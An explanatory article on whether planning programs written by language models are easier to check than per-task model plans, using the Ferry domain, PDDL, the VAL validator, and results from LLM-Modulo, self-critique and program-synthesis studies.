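# Whether planning programs written by language models can be checked where step-by-step model plans cannot

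## Two ways to plan with a language model

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out a course of action in advance. A planning problem consists of a starting situation, a goal and a set of possible actions, and a solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Planning software usually finds such a sequence by searching through the possibilities. A user can instead describe the problem to a large language model, the type of text-generating system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have it write out a plan.

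A user can plan with a language model in two ways. In per-task planning, the user asks the model for a new plan for each problem. The user can instead ask the model once for a program, then run it on every problem of the same kind. Such a program is a planning program, though most researchers call it a generalized plan. Its advocates argue that people can read a program, test it and perhaps prove it correct before relying on it, whereas a per-task plan doesn't exist until the problem arises. How far that argument holds depends on what people check and what they check it against, and a very small example shows most of the difficulties.

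### The Ferry domain

Ferry is a standard test problem in planning research. A ferry carries cars between places, one car at a time, and every place is reachable from every other. The fixed rules of such a problem make up its domain: the kinds of facts that can hold, and the actions that change them. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) lists four kinds of fact for Ferry. The fact at-ferry(x) means that the ferry is at place x, at(c, x) that car c is at place x, on(c) that car c is aboard, and empty-ferry that nothing is aboard. There are three actions:

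| Action | Facts it requires | Facts it removes | Facts it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| sail(x, y) | at-ferry(x), with x and y different | at-ferry(x) | at-ferry(y) |
| board(c, x) | at-ferry(x), at(c, x), empty-ferry | at(c, x), empty-ferry | on(c) |
| debark(c, x) | at-ferry(x), on(c) | on(c) | at(c, x), empty-ferry |

The ferry can carry only one car at a time because boarding requires empty-ferry and also removes it, so a second car cannot board until the first has left. The table has no separate rule for this limit.

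Researchers write domains in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. It goes back to a 1998 planning competition, for which Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, in *PDDL*, set down a common notation. The board action looks like this in PDDL, where a question mark starts the name of a placeholder:

```
(:action board
  :parameters (?car ?loc)
  :precondition (and (at-ferry ?loc) (at ?car ?loc) (empty-ferry))
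  :effect (and (on ?car) (not (at ?car ?loc)) (not (empty-ferry))))
```

A task is one problem within a domain. It adds the objects, a starting state and a goal. A state is the list of facts true at a given moment, and any fact missing from the list counts as false. For example, a task might have three places, A, B and C, and two cars. The ferry starts empty at A, car1 is at B and car2 is at C. The goal is at(car1, C) and at(car2, A).

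### Checking a plan by hand

A plan is a finite list of actions for one task. It is valid if each action's required facts hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. In symbols, an action *a* is applicable in a state *s* when its preconditions are a subset of *s*, and carrying it out gives the new state

*s*′ = (*s* \ removed(*a*)) ∪ added(*a*).

That is the definition which Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026), in *GenePlan*, use, and it is mechanical enough to apply with pencil and paper. Here is a seven-action plan for the two-car task, with the state after every step:

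| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | at-ferry(A), at(car1, B), at(car2, C), empty-ferry |
| 1 | sail(A, B) | at-ferry(B), at(car1, B), at(car2, C), empty-ferry |
| 2 | board(car1, B) | at-ferry(B), on(car1), at(car2, C) |
| 3 | sail(B, C) | at-ferry(C), on(car1), at(car2, C) |
| 4 | debark(car1, C) | at-ferry(C), at(car1, C), at(car2, C), empty-ferry |
| 5 | board(car2, C) | at-ferry(C), at(car1, C), on(car2) |
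| 6 | sail(C, A) | at-ferry(A), at(car1, C), on(car2) |
| 7 | debark(car2, A) | at-ferry(A), at(car1, C), at(car2, A), empty-ferry |

A reader can check each row by looking up its required facts in the row above. Step 5, for example, requires at-ferry(C), at(car2, C) and empty-ferry, and all three are true in the state after step 4. The last row contains both goal facts, so the plan is valid.

A plan can fail this check in two ways. The first is that an action can't be carried out. If someone leaves out step 4 and tries to board car2 straight after step 3, the ferry and car2 are both at C, but the action fails because car1 is still aboard and empty-ferry is therefore missing from the state. The second is that every action works but the plan doesn't reach the goal. If the plan stops after step 6, car2 is on the ferry at A, but the goal is for car2 to be *at* A, which is a different fact in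 this domain. A plan validator is a program that does this check automatically.

### A program that writes the plans

In per-task planning, the language model would receive the domain and the task and produce the seven actions itself. For another task it would start again. But the seven actions follow an obvious pattern. For each car in the wrong place, sail to it, board it, sail to its destination and unload it. Written as a Python function, the pattern takes eight lines:

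```python
def get_plan(at, goal, ferry):
    plan = []
    for car in goal:
        if at[car] != goal[car]:
            if ferry != at[car]: plan += [f"sail({ferry}, {at[car]})"]
            plan += [f"board({car}, {at[car]})", f"sail({at[car]}, {goal[car]})", f"debark({car}, {goal[car]})"]
            ferry = goal[car]
    return plan
```

The function takes three inputs. `at` is a lookup table of each car's starting place, `goal` is a lookup table of destinations for the cars in the goal, and `ferry` is the ferry's starting place. For the task above, `at` pairs car1 with B and car2 with C, `goal` pairs car1 with C and car2 with A, and `ferry` is A.

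The loop takes car1 first. It is at B and has to go to C, so it passes the test in the fourth line. The ferry is at A, so the fifth line adds sail(A, B). The sixth line adds board(car1, B), sail(B, C) and debark(car1, C), and the seventh records that the ferry is now at C. The loop then takes car2, which is at C and has to go to A. The ferry is already at C, so the fifth line adds nothing, and the sixth adds board(car2, C), sail(C, A) and debark(car2, A). These are the same seven actions as in the table, so the table serves as the check on this run of the program too.

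If car2 had come first in the goal, the program would have returned a plan of eight actions, in which the ferry fetches car2 from C, returns to A with it, and then sails empty to B. That plan is also valid. The program does not try to find the shortest route, and most research on planning programs accepts any valid plan. The program also does not move cars that have no destination. This matters because the goal in Ferry may cover only some of the cars, according to *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011).

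Murray and colleagues define a generalized plan as a function that maps every task in a given set to a valid plan. A program therefore counts as a generalized plan only for a particular set of tasks, and it does not qualify if it fails on any one of them.

### Where planning programs come from

The idea is about fifty years older than the language models. At the Stanford Research Institute, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, worked with a mobile robot whose planner, STRIPS, produced plans such as "go through door D1 from room R1 to room R2, then push BOX1 back through D1 into R1". They wanted to reuse such plans with other doors, rooms and boxes. They could not simply replace every name with a placeholder, because some names may have to stay if an action works in only one room. Simple replacement also keeps accidental features of the original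 task. In this plan, the box ends up in the room where the robot started, though the actions don't require that. So they gave each occurrence of a name its own placeholder, went back over the proof that each action's preconditions hold, and made placeholders match only where the proof required it. The resulting plan was for going from any room into an adjacent one and pushing a box from there into an adjacent third room.

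Fikes and his co-authors also found a bug in their generalized plan for pushing two boxes to two places. The plan worked in the original task, but if someone used the same box for both, STRIPS would infer that one box was in two places at once. They called this an "embarrassment" and fixed it by requiring the boxes to be different.

A plan with placeholders still has a fixed number of steps, so a two-car Ferry plan generalized this way would carry any two cars but not three. To handle varying numbers of objects, a plan needs loops, which repeat a stretch of actions, and branches, which choose between actions according to the state. Much of the early work on plans with loops relied heavily on theorem-proving. Levesque (2005), in *Planning with Loops*, separated generating a plan from verifying it afterwards. Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein (2010), in *A new representation and associated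 algorithms for generalized planning*, give a one-line example for towers of blocks: while some block has nothing on top of it and isn't on the table, move it to the table. This takes apart any number of towers of any height. They also point out that plans with loops and branches come close to being programs, and no general procedure can determine when an arbitrary program will work, or even whether it will stop.

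*A review of generalized planning* (Jiménez, Segovia-Aguas and Jonsson, 2019) describes generalized plans written as decision rules, finite-state machines, grammars and several other notations. One of these notations was already called a "planning program". *Generalized Planning With Procedural Domain Control Knowledge* (2019) uses the term for a small formal language with conditional statements and loops, which is much narrower than the ordinary Python that language models write.

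Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023) took the step to Python in *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model released that year, a PDDL domain with two example tasks and had it write a function that turns the objects, starting state and goal of any task in that domain into a plan. They also told it to use a simple strategy without search, because it otherwise tended to propose a search procedure, which would have amounted to reimplementing ordinary planning software.

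One of GPT-4's programs for Ferry has the same loop as the eight lines above, spread over about twenty lines, but it lacks the test in the fourth line. If a car is already where it should be, the program sends the ferry to it, loads it and unloads it on the spot, so the plan has unnecessary steps but is still valid.

### Training tasks, held-out tasks and coverage

To find out whether such a program works, researchers have to run it on tasks, and the choice of tasks matters a lot. Training tasks are the few tasks that they include in the prompt or use to test and repair the program while the model is writing it. Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) call these debugging tasks in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*. Held-out tasks are used only to evaluate the finished program, and they tend to be larger. In the Ferry experiments of Silver and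 colleagues, the training tasks have 13 to 20 objects and the held-out tasks have 30 to 50.

Both sets usually come from an instance generator, a piece of code that produces random tasks in a domain. *PDDL Generators*, by Seipp, Torralba and Hoffmann, collects generators for about sixty domains. Its Ferry generator takes a number of places and a number of cars and picks each car's start and destination at random. This design determines which situations can occur, and it gives every car a destination, for example. Stein and colleagues note that generators usually produce only a subset of the tasks a domain permits, and that in Ferry no car starts aboard the ferry and the goal never specifies the ferry's position.

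The eight-line program assumes that no car starts aboard the ferry. Such a car would have no entry in the table `at`, so the fourth line would stop with an error. GPT-4's program also fails when a car has no destination, because it would order the ferry to sail to a place called "None". A thousand tests would reveal neither fault if the generator never produces these situations, whether the tests were training tasks or held-out ones.

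The usual score is coverage, the share of tasks for which the program returns a valid plan within a time limit. Silver and colleagues allow 30 seconds per task, and Stein and colleagues allow 45. A program's output can depend on the order in which it receives the objects and facts, as it did with the two cars, so Stein and colleagues run each task in four random orders and count it as solved only if all four runs succeed.

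Coverage in this sense describes a sample. Srivastava and colleagues define a stricter quantity, domain coverage. For a generalized plan Π, let *S*ₙ(Π) be the number of tasks with *n* objects that it solves and *T*ₙ the number of solvable tasks with *n* objects. The domain coverage at size *n* is *S*ₙ(Π)/*T*ₙ, and its limit as *n* grows is the asymptotic domain coverage. This is closer to what one would like to know about a program, but as Jiménez and colleagues remark, finding the two numbers means solving large sets of tasks and is often infeasible. Researchers therefore use samples of tasks and rely on generators to produce them.

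### The three advantages

In their related-work section, before reporting any measurements, Silver and colleagues give three reasons to try having a language model write planning programs. People can inspect and validate a program. Running it can be much faster and cheaper than querying the model for each new task. Programs can also scale to tasks of any size, while a model is limited by its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once.

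Stein and colleagues note that planning programs require model calls for each domain instead of each task. If writing and repairing a program takes as much model time as producing twenty plans, the program starts to save model time at about the twenty-first task. Someone with only one task to solve saves none.

Task size has a similar effect in Ferry. The eight-line program uses at most four actions per misplaced car, so a task with 500 such cars may need 2,000 actions. A model planning task by task has to write out every action and keep track of the state. The program repeats its loop 500 times, and its text stays the same. Stein and colleagues add the condition that the generalized plan is correct, which matters because an incorrect program scales just as easily.

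The rest of the case depends on inspection and validation, which are separate activities. Inspecting a program means reading it. A reader of the eight lines can see, without running them, that if the ferry starts empty it will be empty again whenever the next car boards, because every pass through the loop ends with an unloading. Per-task planning has no obvious counterpart to this, since no fixed text specifies how the model will produce the next plan. Validating a program, in the sense of Silver and colleagues, means running it on tasks and checking the resulting plans. The contrast with per-task planning is much less clear here, because the check in the seven-step table needed only the rules, the task and the list of actions. It would have gone the same way if a language model had written that list directly.

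## The argument for programs, and whether model plans are really uncheckable

If a language model's finished plan is as easy to check as a program's, the usual case for planning programs needs a closer look. Step by step, it goes roughly like this:

1. A planning program is a fixed object. Its text stays the same from one task to the next.
2. People can read a fixed object, test it and perhaps prove it correct before they use it.
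3. The plan that a language model will write for the next task doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check it before use.
4. A planning program therefore gives more assurance than per-task planning.

Steps 1 and 2 are reasonable for ordinary code, although a check can miss things, as happened with the Ferry generator. The argument goes wrong at step 3, because "before use" can mean either before a task arrives or before the plan is carried out. Before a task arrives, there is no plan to check. But once the model has written a plan, someone can check all of it before the first action is carried out, in time to avoid sending the ferry to the wrong place.

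A planning method is sound if it never returns an invalid plan. A language model on its own is not sound, but running each plan through a working validator and discarding those that fail makes the method sound. This requires one extra program run per plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used this check in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, where they tested per-task planning. Yet the same three researchers strongly state the usual view in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026), writing that calling the model separately for each task means "losing all soundness guarantees".

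### The plan, the model and the reasoning text

Step 3 probably seems more convincing than it is because people call per-task planning "opaque" without saying which part of it they mean. The model is opaque because nobody can read its parameters, of which DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in the 2025 study, has 671 billion, the way one reads eight lines of Python. The plan is not opaque, because it is a list of actions with defined effects. Many recent models also write out a long passage of reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this text, but it may not describe how the model arrived at the plan.

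A plan can be checked without knowing how it was produced. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes a space operations project in which people write plans and software checks them without access to what the people were thinking. Plans from conventional planning software can also be checked, even though the planner may search through a huge number of states that no person ever looks at. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) explains that a separate validator helps because it should be much simpler than the planner, which makes it easier for people to inspect and less likely to contain mistakes. If that is a good reason to trust a planner's output after validation, it is an equally good reason to trust a language model's.

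### How a validator checks a plan

VAL is the validator that most planning competitions use. Howey and his co-authors, at the University of Strathclyde, developed it for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. For simple actions like those in Ferry, the core of the procedure fits in five lines:

```python
def is_valid(plan, state, goal):
    for action in plan:
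        if not action.requires <= state: return False
        state = (state - action.removes) | action.adds
    return goal <= state
```

Here `state` and `goal` are sets of facts, and `<=` tests whether one set is contained in another. The fourth line is the formula for *s*′ from the Ferry example. A real validator also has to read the PDDL files, check that each action exists and has suitable objects, and handle conditions that aren't facts, such as Ferry's requirement that the two places in a sailing be different.

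The loop checks each action once, so the seven-action plan takes seven rounds and a 2,000-action plan takes 2,000. Planning is hard because there are so many possible sequences, but the validator only has to follow one. Because every action has exactly one outcome, an executable plan has exactly one sequence of states, which Howey and colleagues call its trace. The check therefore covers everything that can happen under the rules. It doesn't rely on a sample of situations, so it doesn't matter what an instance generator leaves out.

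If a plan is flawed, VAL identifies the flaw and suggests a repair. If the Ferry plan lacked step 4, for instance, VAL would advise making empty-ferry true before car2 boards. When one of GPT-4's programs produced a bad plan, Silver and colleagues sent GPT-4 this kind of advice and asked it to repair the program. So people who test planning programs rely on the same validator as people who check model plans.

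VAL also handles actions that take time and quantities that change continuously, which makes the check harder. If a battery must never fall below some level while a spacecraft is working, VAL has to check the charge throughout that period, not just before and after. Howey and colleagues had to restrict the equations that people can use so that this problem stays solvable.

In ordinary domains the check is fast. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, timed VAL on plans from 27 competition domains, and the slowest check it completed took 0.63 seconds.

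They also found that VAL crashed on 111 competition tasks, sometimes rejected valid plans, and accepted some invalid ones. In their example of an invalid plan that VAL accepted, an action requires the fact P(OA, OB), but the state contains only P(O, AOB). VAL treated the two facts as the same because their object names spell the same thing when run together. The competition tasks had never revealed this bug, much as the Ferry generator never exposes some faults in programs.

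They wrote a new validator and used Isabelle/HOL, software that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that it accepts a plan if and only if the task is well formed and the plan is valid. A sceptic still has to trust the code that reads the PDDL files, Isabelle itself, and the formal definition of a valid plan. But that definition takes about 50 lines, compared with 224 for the corresponding part of VAL. Abdulaziz and Koller later did the same for plans whose actions have durations, and their validator never took more than a second to check a plan.

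People only have to do a proof like this once, because the same validator works for every domain written in the supported part of PDDL, whereas a proof about a planning program covers one program in one domain. Many researchers don't use a proved validator, though, or even VAL. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), for example, uses a custom checker that reads the actions, tests their preconditions and confirms that the final state meets the goal. People understandably write their own checkers, since the core is so short, but each new one can have new bugs.

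A validator checks a plan only against the rules it is given. If the Ferry rules leave out the tides, a valid plan may still run the ferry aground. A planning program tested against the same rules would have the same problem, so this doesn't favour either approach. Some domains have no formal rules, so a validator can't check plans there.

### What a program offers that a validated plan does not

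A validator can reject a bad plan but can't supply a good one. Suppose a ferry company receives a new task every morning and asks a language model for a plan. If the plan fails validation, the company knows not to use it but still needs a plan for that day's task.

This is a question of completeness. A planning program is complete for a stated set of tasks if it returns a valid plan for every task in the set. Adding a validator makes any source of plans sound, but not complete. The company can know in advance that it will get a valid plan only if it knows something about the source. If the source is a fixed program, the company can at least try to learn this by studying the code, since the same code will run later.

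How much you learn from checking a program depends on how you check it. A program that has passed thirty tests has a good record on thirty tasks, but so does a language model that has solved thirty tasks. A proof that the program solves every task in some set would be worth far more. The table compares the options, assuming that the validator and the rules are correct.

| Source of the plan | Can an invalid plan get through? | Does anyone know in advance that a valid plan will come? |
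|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | Yes | No |
| Language model with validator | No | No |
| Tested program alone | Yes | No |
| Tested program with validator | No | No |
| Program proved correct for a set of tasks | No, for tasks in the set | Yes, for tasks in the set |

For the task at hand, a validated plan from a language model gives more assurance than an unvalidated plan from a program that has only passed tests. This is roughly the opposite of step 4. The user can easily remove the program's disadvantage by validating its plans too. If GPT-4's Ferry program ordered a sailing to "None", the validator would reject its plan, and the company would again have none.

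So the advantage of a program is that people can check it once, in advance, for many tasks. This matters most when tasks arrive often, when there is no time to try again after a failure, or when someone has to approve a system before it goes into service.

### Letting the model propose and a validator decide

If a validator decides which plans to accept, the model that writes them doesn't have to be reliable. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design based on this idea, called LLM-Modulo. The language model writes a candidate plan, and a group of "critics" examines it. Some critics check hard requirements, which VAL can do for PDDL tasks. Others judge softer matters such as style, and may themselves be language models. If all the critics that check hard requirements accept the plan, the system returns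 it. Otherwise, a controller collects the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of this loop because someone who prompts a model repeatedly until the answer looks right may be supplying the answer without noticing. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was similarly picking up unintended cues from the people around it. In LLM-Modulo, people help once per domain, to get the rules right, and once per task, to fill gaps in its description. They therefore do much of their work in advance and for many tasks, as they would with a planning program, but they work on the rules instead of the method of solution.

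The system is sound because its critics are sound, but the same paper notes that its completeness depends on whether the model can come up with a suitable plan. In Blocksworld, a standard domain in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks, the model found a valid plan within 15 rounds for 82% of tasks. In Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, it did so for 70%. In a version of Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and facts, it did so for only about 10%. The rest of those tasks ended with no plan rather than a wrong one, after up to 15 calls each.

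The repeated calls are the other main drawback. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that conventional planners can be orders of magnitude more efficient on tasks those planners can solve. They see LLM-Modulo as useful mainly for problems that conventional planners can't easily take on, such as planning travel from a written request. On a travel-planning benchmark, the best earlier method with GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded 0.7% of the time. The critics made the system about six times as successful, which would still be a success rate of only about 4%.

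One might hope that enough retries would always produce a valid plan in the end. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tried this with GPT-4, giving it the same Blocksworld prompt again and again until VAL accepted a plan. A single attempt solved 40 of 100 tasks. If every attempt at every task had an independent 40% chance of success, the share solved within 15 attempts would be

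1 − 0.6¹⁵ ≈ 99.95%.

In fact, 15 attempts solved 68 tasks, and 25 attempts solved 72. GPT-4 evidently failed on some tasks almost every time, so more calls on those tasks mostly added expense without solving them.

Some forms of feedback helped. GPT-4 solved 87 of the 100 tasks when the prompt included the first error in the previous plan, but only 60 when the prompt just said that the plan was wrong, which was fewer than with no feedback. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having many guesses and a sound verifier. This fits the results on their other test problems well, but the score of 87 suggests that a specific error message also helps in Blocksworld.

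### How often models now get the plan right

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and per-task planning has improved a great deal since then. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) found that about 3% of plans from GPT-3-generation models could be carried out and reached the goal. Kambhampati and colleagues found that about 12% of GPT-4's plans did.

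Corrêa and colleagues tested later models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that the models couldn't have seen them in training. Many of the tasks are very large. Those in Blocksworld have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in an older benchmark. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked its plan. Three conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task.

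The researchers also ran a second version of the tasks, with all the names replaced by random strings. Their structure stays the same, so the planners do equally well, but a model can no longer get hints from words like "truck" or "stack". The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved.

| System | Type | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | language model | 245 | 231 |
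| Scorpion Maidu | planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | language model | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | planner | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | language model | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | language model | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the planners, including Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, which both won tracks of the 2023 competition. Some of the models' valid plans were also very long, such as GPT-5's 1,729-step plan in Miconic, a domain about an elevator and its passengers. This weakens the argument that models can't keep track of long plans, though most of the valid plans were much shorter. Given these results, people can no longer argue for planning programs on the grounds that language models can't plan.

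Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, almost a third, and its results varied a lot by domain. It solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where an agent collects spanners and tightens nuts, but only 16 in Rovers, where several vehicles explore a planet, and 15 in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. A user with VAL would find out about each failure right away, but couldn't have known beforehand which tasks would fail. Newer models may well do better, and a second attempt might solve some of the failed tasks, but the user still couldn't be sure in advance that a given task would be solved.

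The computing power and energy that language models need are still a serious drawback. The planners typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models use orders of magnitude more energy. This makes a planning program more attractive to someone with many tasks.

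### Models that check their own plans

A user without a validator could ask the model to check its own plan. One reason to expect this to work is that checking a plan is much easier than finding one. Stechly and colleagues point out that this reasoning applies to step-by-step procedures and may not apply to a language model, which could be recalling familiar patterns instead of following such a procedure.

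They had GPT-4 write a plan, judge it, and revise it if the verdict was negative, for up to 15 rounds. In Blocksworld this raised the number of solved tasks from 40 to 55 out of 100, compared with 87 with VAL. In the version with misleading names, it lowered the number from four to zero. When they tested the verdicts separately, GPT-4 approved 64 of 345 invalid Blocksworld plans. With the misleading names, it rejected 100 of 103 valid plans, so the system discarded valid plans and kept revising until it ran out of rounds.

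Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) got much better results in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. Their prompt gives the model the domain's rules and tells it to follow the validator's procedure in prose, going through the plan action by action, checking each precondition and working out the next state. With self-checking, Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 49.8% to 89.3% on Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 68% to 89.5%. Taking a majority vote over five separate checks came close to the results with VAL in the loop. The earlier pessimism about self-checking was therefore too general, although differences in models and prompts make it hard to say how much of the gain came from the new instructions.

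On harder tasks, such as Logistics with up to four cities and eight packages, self-checking raised the success rate only from 18.9% to 32.8%. The smaller model Gemma-2 27B improved a little in Logistics and not at all in Blocksworld.

Even at 89.3%, about one final plan in ten was invalid, and the researchers know this only because they ran VAL afterwards. In any domain with PDDL rules, a user who relies on the model's self-check instead gives up near-certainty to save less than a second of computing. Self-checking makes more sense for tasks that have no validator, which are Bohnet and colleagues' main interest, but even there it is better treated as a way to get more good plans than as a way to verify them.

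### Whether the reasoning text can serve as the check

A person could read the reasoning text, instead of asking for a verdict, and judge whether the model approached the task sensibly. In per-task planning, this is the closest equivalent to reading a program. This check works only if the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

Corrêa and colleagues examined the reasoning text that the Gemini models make available. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, but never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. These identifications were correct, so the text contains real information about the tasks. The researchers worried that the model might be drawing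 on solutions it had seen in training.

Recognising a domain may not have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro much. If it had, the random names should have done less harm in the four domains the model recognised than in the four it never recognised. Instead, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group. This is only weak evidence, because the numbers are small and the domains differ in other ways. Still, someone reading the text could easily have overestimated how much recognition mattered.

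Stechly and colleagues saw a clearer mismatch in GPT-4. They gave it arithmetic expressions that all equal 24 and asked it to work out each one and judge whether it was correct. GPT-4 calculated 24 in 81.6% of cases but called the expression correct in only 79.1%, so in at least some cases its verdict contradicted its own correct calculation. When it criticised plans, it also often made false statements about whether an action's preconditions were met.

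These results don't settle whether the reasoning text of current models is faithful, because they come from an older model and a study designed to test something else. A proper test would have to interfere with the process, for instance by changing a step in the text and checking whether the plan changes to match.

The text a model writes while working out a plan can also be very long. On the tasks with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), which is tens of thousands of words for a single plan. Even if this text were perfectly faithful, it would only explain how the model solved one task. For the next task, the model writes new text, which arrives together with a new plan that a validator can check directly.

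## What passing the training tests shows

A planning program is nearly always tested first on its training tasks. But the model is usually allowed to rewrite the program until it passes, which makes a pass harder to interpret.

### Write, test, repair

Silver and colleagues gave GPT-4 three prompts in a row. In the first, they provided the PDDL domain and two training tasks and asked for a short summary of the domain in words. They cut long tasks down to ten objects of each type and ten facts of each kind to fit GPT-4's context window. In the second prompt, they told GPT-4 that a simple strategy solves every task in the domain without search, and asked for that strategy. In the third, they asked GPT-4 to write the strategy as a Python function.

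A script then ran the function on the training tasks one at a time, starting with the two from the prompt. If the function returned a valid plan within 30 seconds, the script moved on to the next task. At the first failure, GPT-4 received the task and one of four error reports:

| What went wrong | What the report contained |
|---|---|
| The code crashed | Python's error message and the place where the crash happened |
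| The code ran for more than 30 seconds | A warning about a possible infinite loop and the place the code had reached |
| The output wasn't a properly written plan | The faulty action and a list of the actions that exist |
| The plan was properly written but invalid | VAL's advice for repairing the plan |

GPT-4 then corrected the code and the script tested it again, up to four times. If the program still failed after the fourth repair, the researchers evaluated it on the held-out tasks anyway, so their results include programs that never passed the training tests. Crashes made up 40% of the errors and invalid plans 34%. GPT-4 tended to make small, local corrections, which work for a missing action but don't help much if the whole strategy is wrong.

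### What GPT-4 achieved

Silver and colleagues tried this ten times in each of seven domains. Each repetition, or seed, had a new conversation and new random tasks, normally ten for training and 30 held out, which makes 300 held-out tasks per domain. Most held-out tasks were much larger than the training tasks. In Heavy, a domain the researchers invented for the study, the training tasks had 3 to 10 objects and the held-out tasks had 100 to 250.

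| Domain | The job | Coverage without repair | Coverage with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | Cross a grid with hills and water | 62% | 100% |
| Delivery | Take newspapers from a base to their readers | 10% | 90% |
| Gripper | Carry balls between rooms | 50% | 90% |
| Ferry | Carry cars between places | 26% | 80% |
| Heavy | Stack items in a box, heaviest first | 20% | 60% |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 0% | 10% |
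| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors | 0% | 1% |

The first repair helped substantially, and later ones helped less. Repair did little for Spanner and Miconic, where GPT-4 had misinterpreted the domain. The locations in Spanner form a one-way corridor, but GPT-4 often treated it as two-way. In Miconic, it often did not account for problems with several buildings, each with its own elevator.

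Nearly every program either solved all its training tasks and then all its held-out tasks, or failed at least one training task and then solved none of the held-out ones. The 90% for Delivery therefore most likely comes from nine programs that solved every held-out task and one that solved none. For GPT-4, coverage mainly estimated how often a new conversation would produce a working program.

Passing the training tests also seems to have been a very good sign that a program would solve held-out tasks, which is surprising with so few training tasks. This may be partly because most of them had no influence on the program. In the vast majority of successful runs, the model used only the two tasks in the prompt, and the others never triggered a repair. With ten training tasks, the finished program had therefore passed eight that were almost as good a test as held-out ones. The domains were also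 easy. Silver and colleagues concede that a person could write a program for every one of them, and a short loop that works for five objects will often work for 200.

This result is for GPT-4 in 2023 and may not hold for other models or domains. GPT-3.5 solved no held-out tasks in six of the seven domains under the same procedure. Later experiments with more domains produced many programs that solve some held-out tasks and fail on others.

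### Testing the strategy before the code

Repairing Python code is an awkward way to fix a wrong strategy, so Stein and colleagues test the strategy before the model writes any code. The model first writes the strategy as pseudocode, a numbered list of steps in English with loops and conditions. Because a computer can't run pseudocode, a language model follows the steps and writes a plan for each of six small training tasks. VAL then checks the plans.

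If a plan fails, the model first has to say which part of the pseudocode caused the mistake and why, a step Stein and colleagues call reflection. It then revises the pseudocode. In Logistics, for example, one version had a truck bring a package to the airport and then loaded the package onto the plane without first unloading it from the truck. VAL rejected the resulting plan because the package was still in the truck, and the model correctly identified the missing step. After at most five revisions, the pipeline keeps the version that solved the most training tasks.

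Stein and colleagues acknowledge that this test is indirect, because a model can make a mistake while following correct pseudocode. Presumably it can also fill a gap in bad pseudocode without anyone noticing. Still, the feedback is always accurate about the plan.

The model then turns the pseudocode into Python and repairs the code, again with a reflection step before each revision. If the program still fails after several repairs, the model starts over from the same pseudocode, with the example task's objects and goal facts reordered. Stein and colleagues tried three starts with up to six repairs each, for at most 21 programs, and five starts with up to three repairs each, for at most 20. The process stops as soon as a program solves all six training tasks. If none does, the pipeline keeps the program that solved the most.

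Stein and colleagues tested this in 17 domains with four language models, with three runs per combination. The training tasks were among the smallest in each collection. In Ferry, they averaged 8 objects, while the held-out tasks averaged 45 and had up to 116. Stein and colleagues report an average coverage of 82% for their best configuration, which used DeepSeek-V3.2. The same model reached 56% with the original prompts from the GPT-4 study and 68% with a reworked version of them. A conventional planner solved 95% of the tasks within the same 45-second limit.

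With only one start, GPT-4o's average coverage fell from 60% to 40%. But Qwen3, a smaller model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, did about as well with one start (65%) as with three (64%). Leaving out the pseudocode tests lowered GPT-4o's coverage from 60% to 49%, and leaving out the reflection on code errors lowered it to 48%.

In 14 of the 17 domains, at least one of the three runs with DeepSeek-V3.2 solved every held-out task. The all-or-nothing pattern no longer held, because some scores fell in between. In Satellite, where satellites have to point instruments and take pictures, average coverage was 45% in one setting and 63% in the other.

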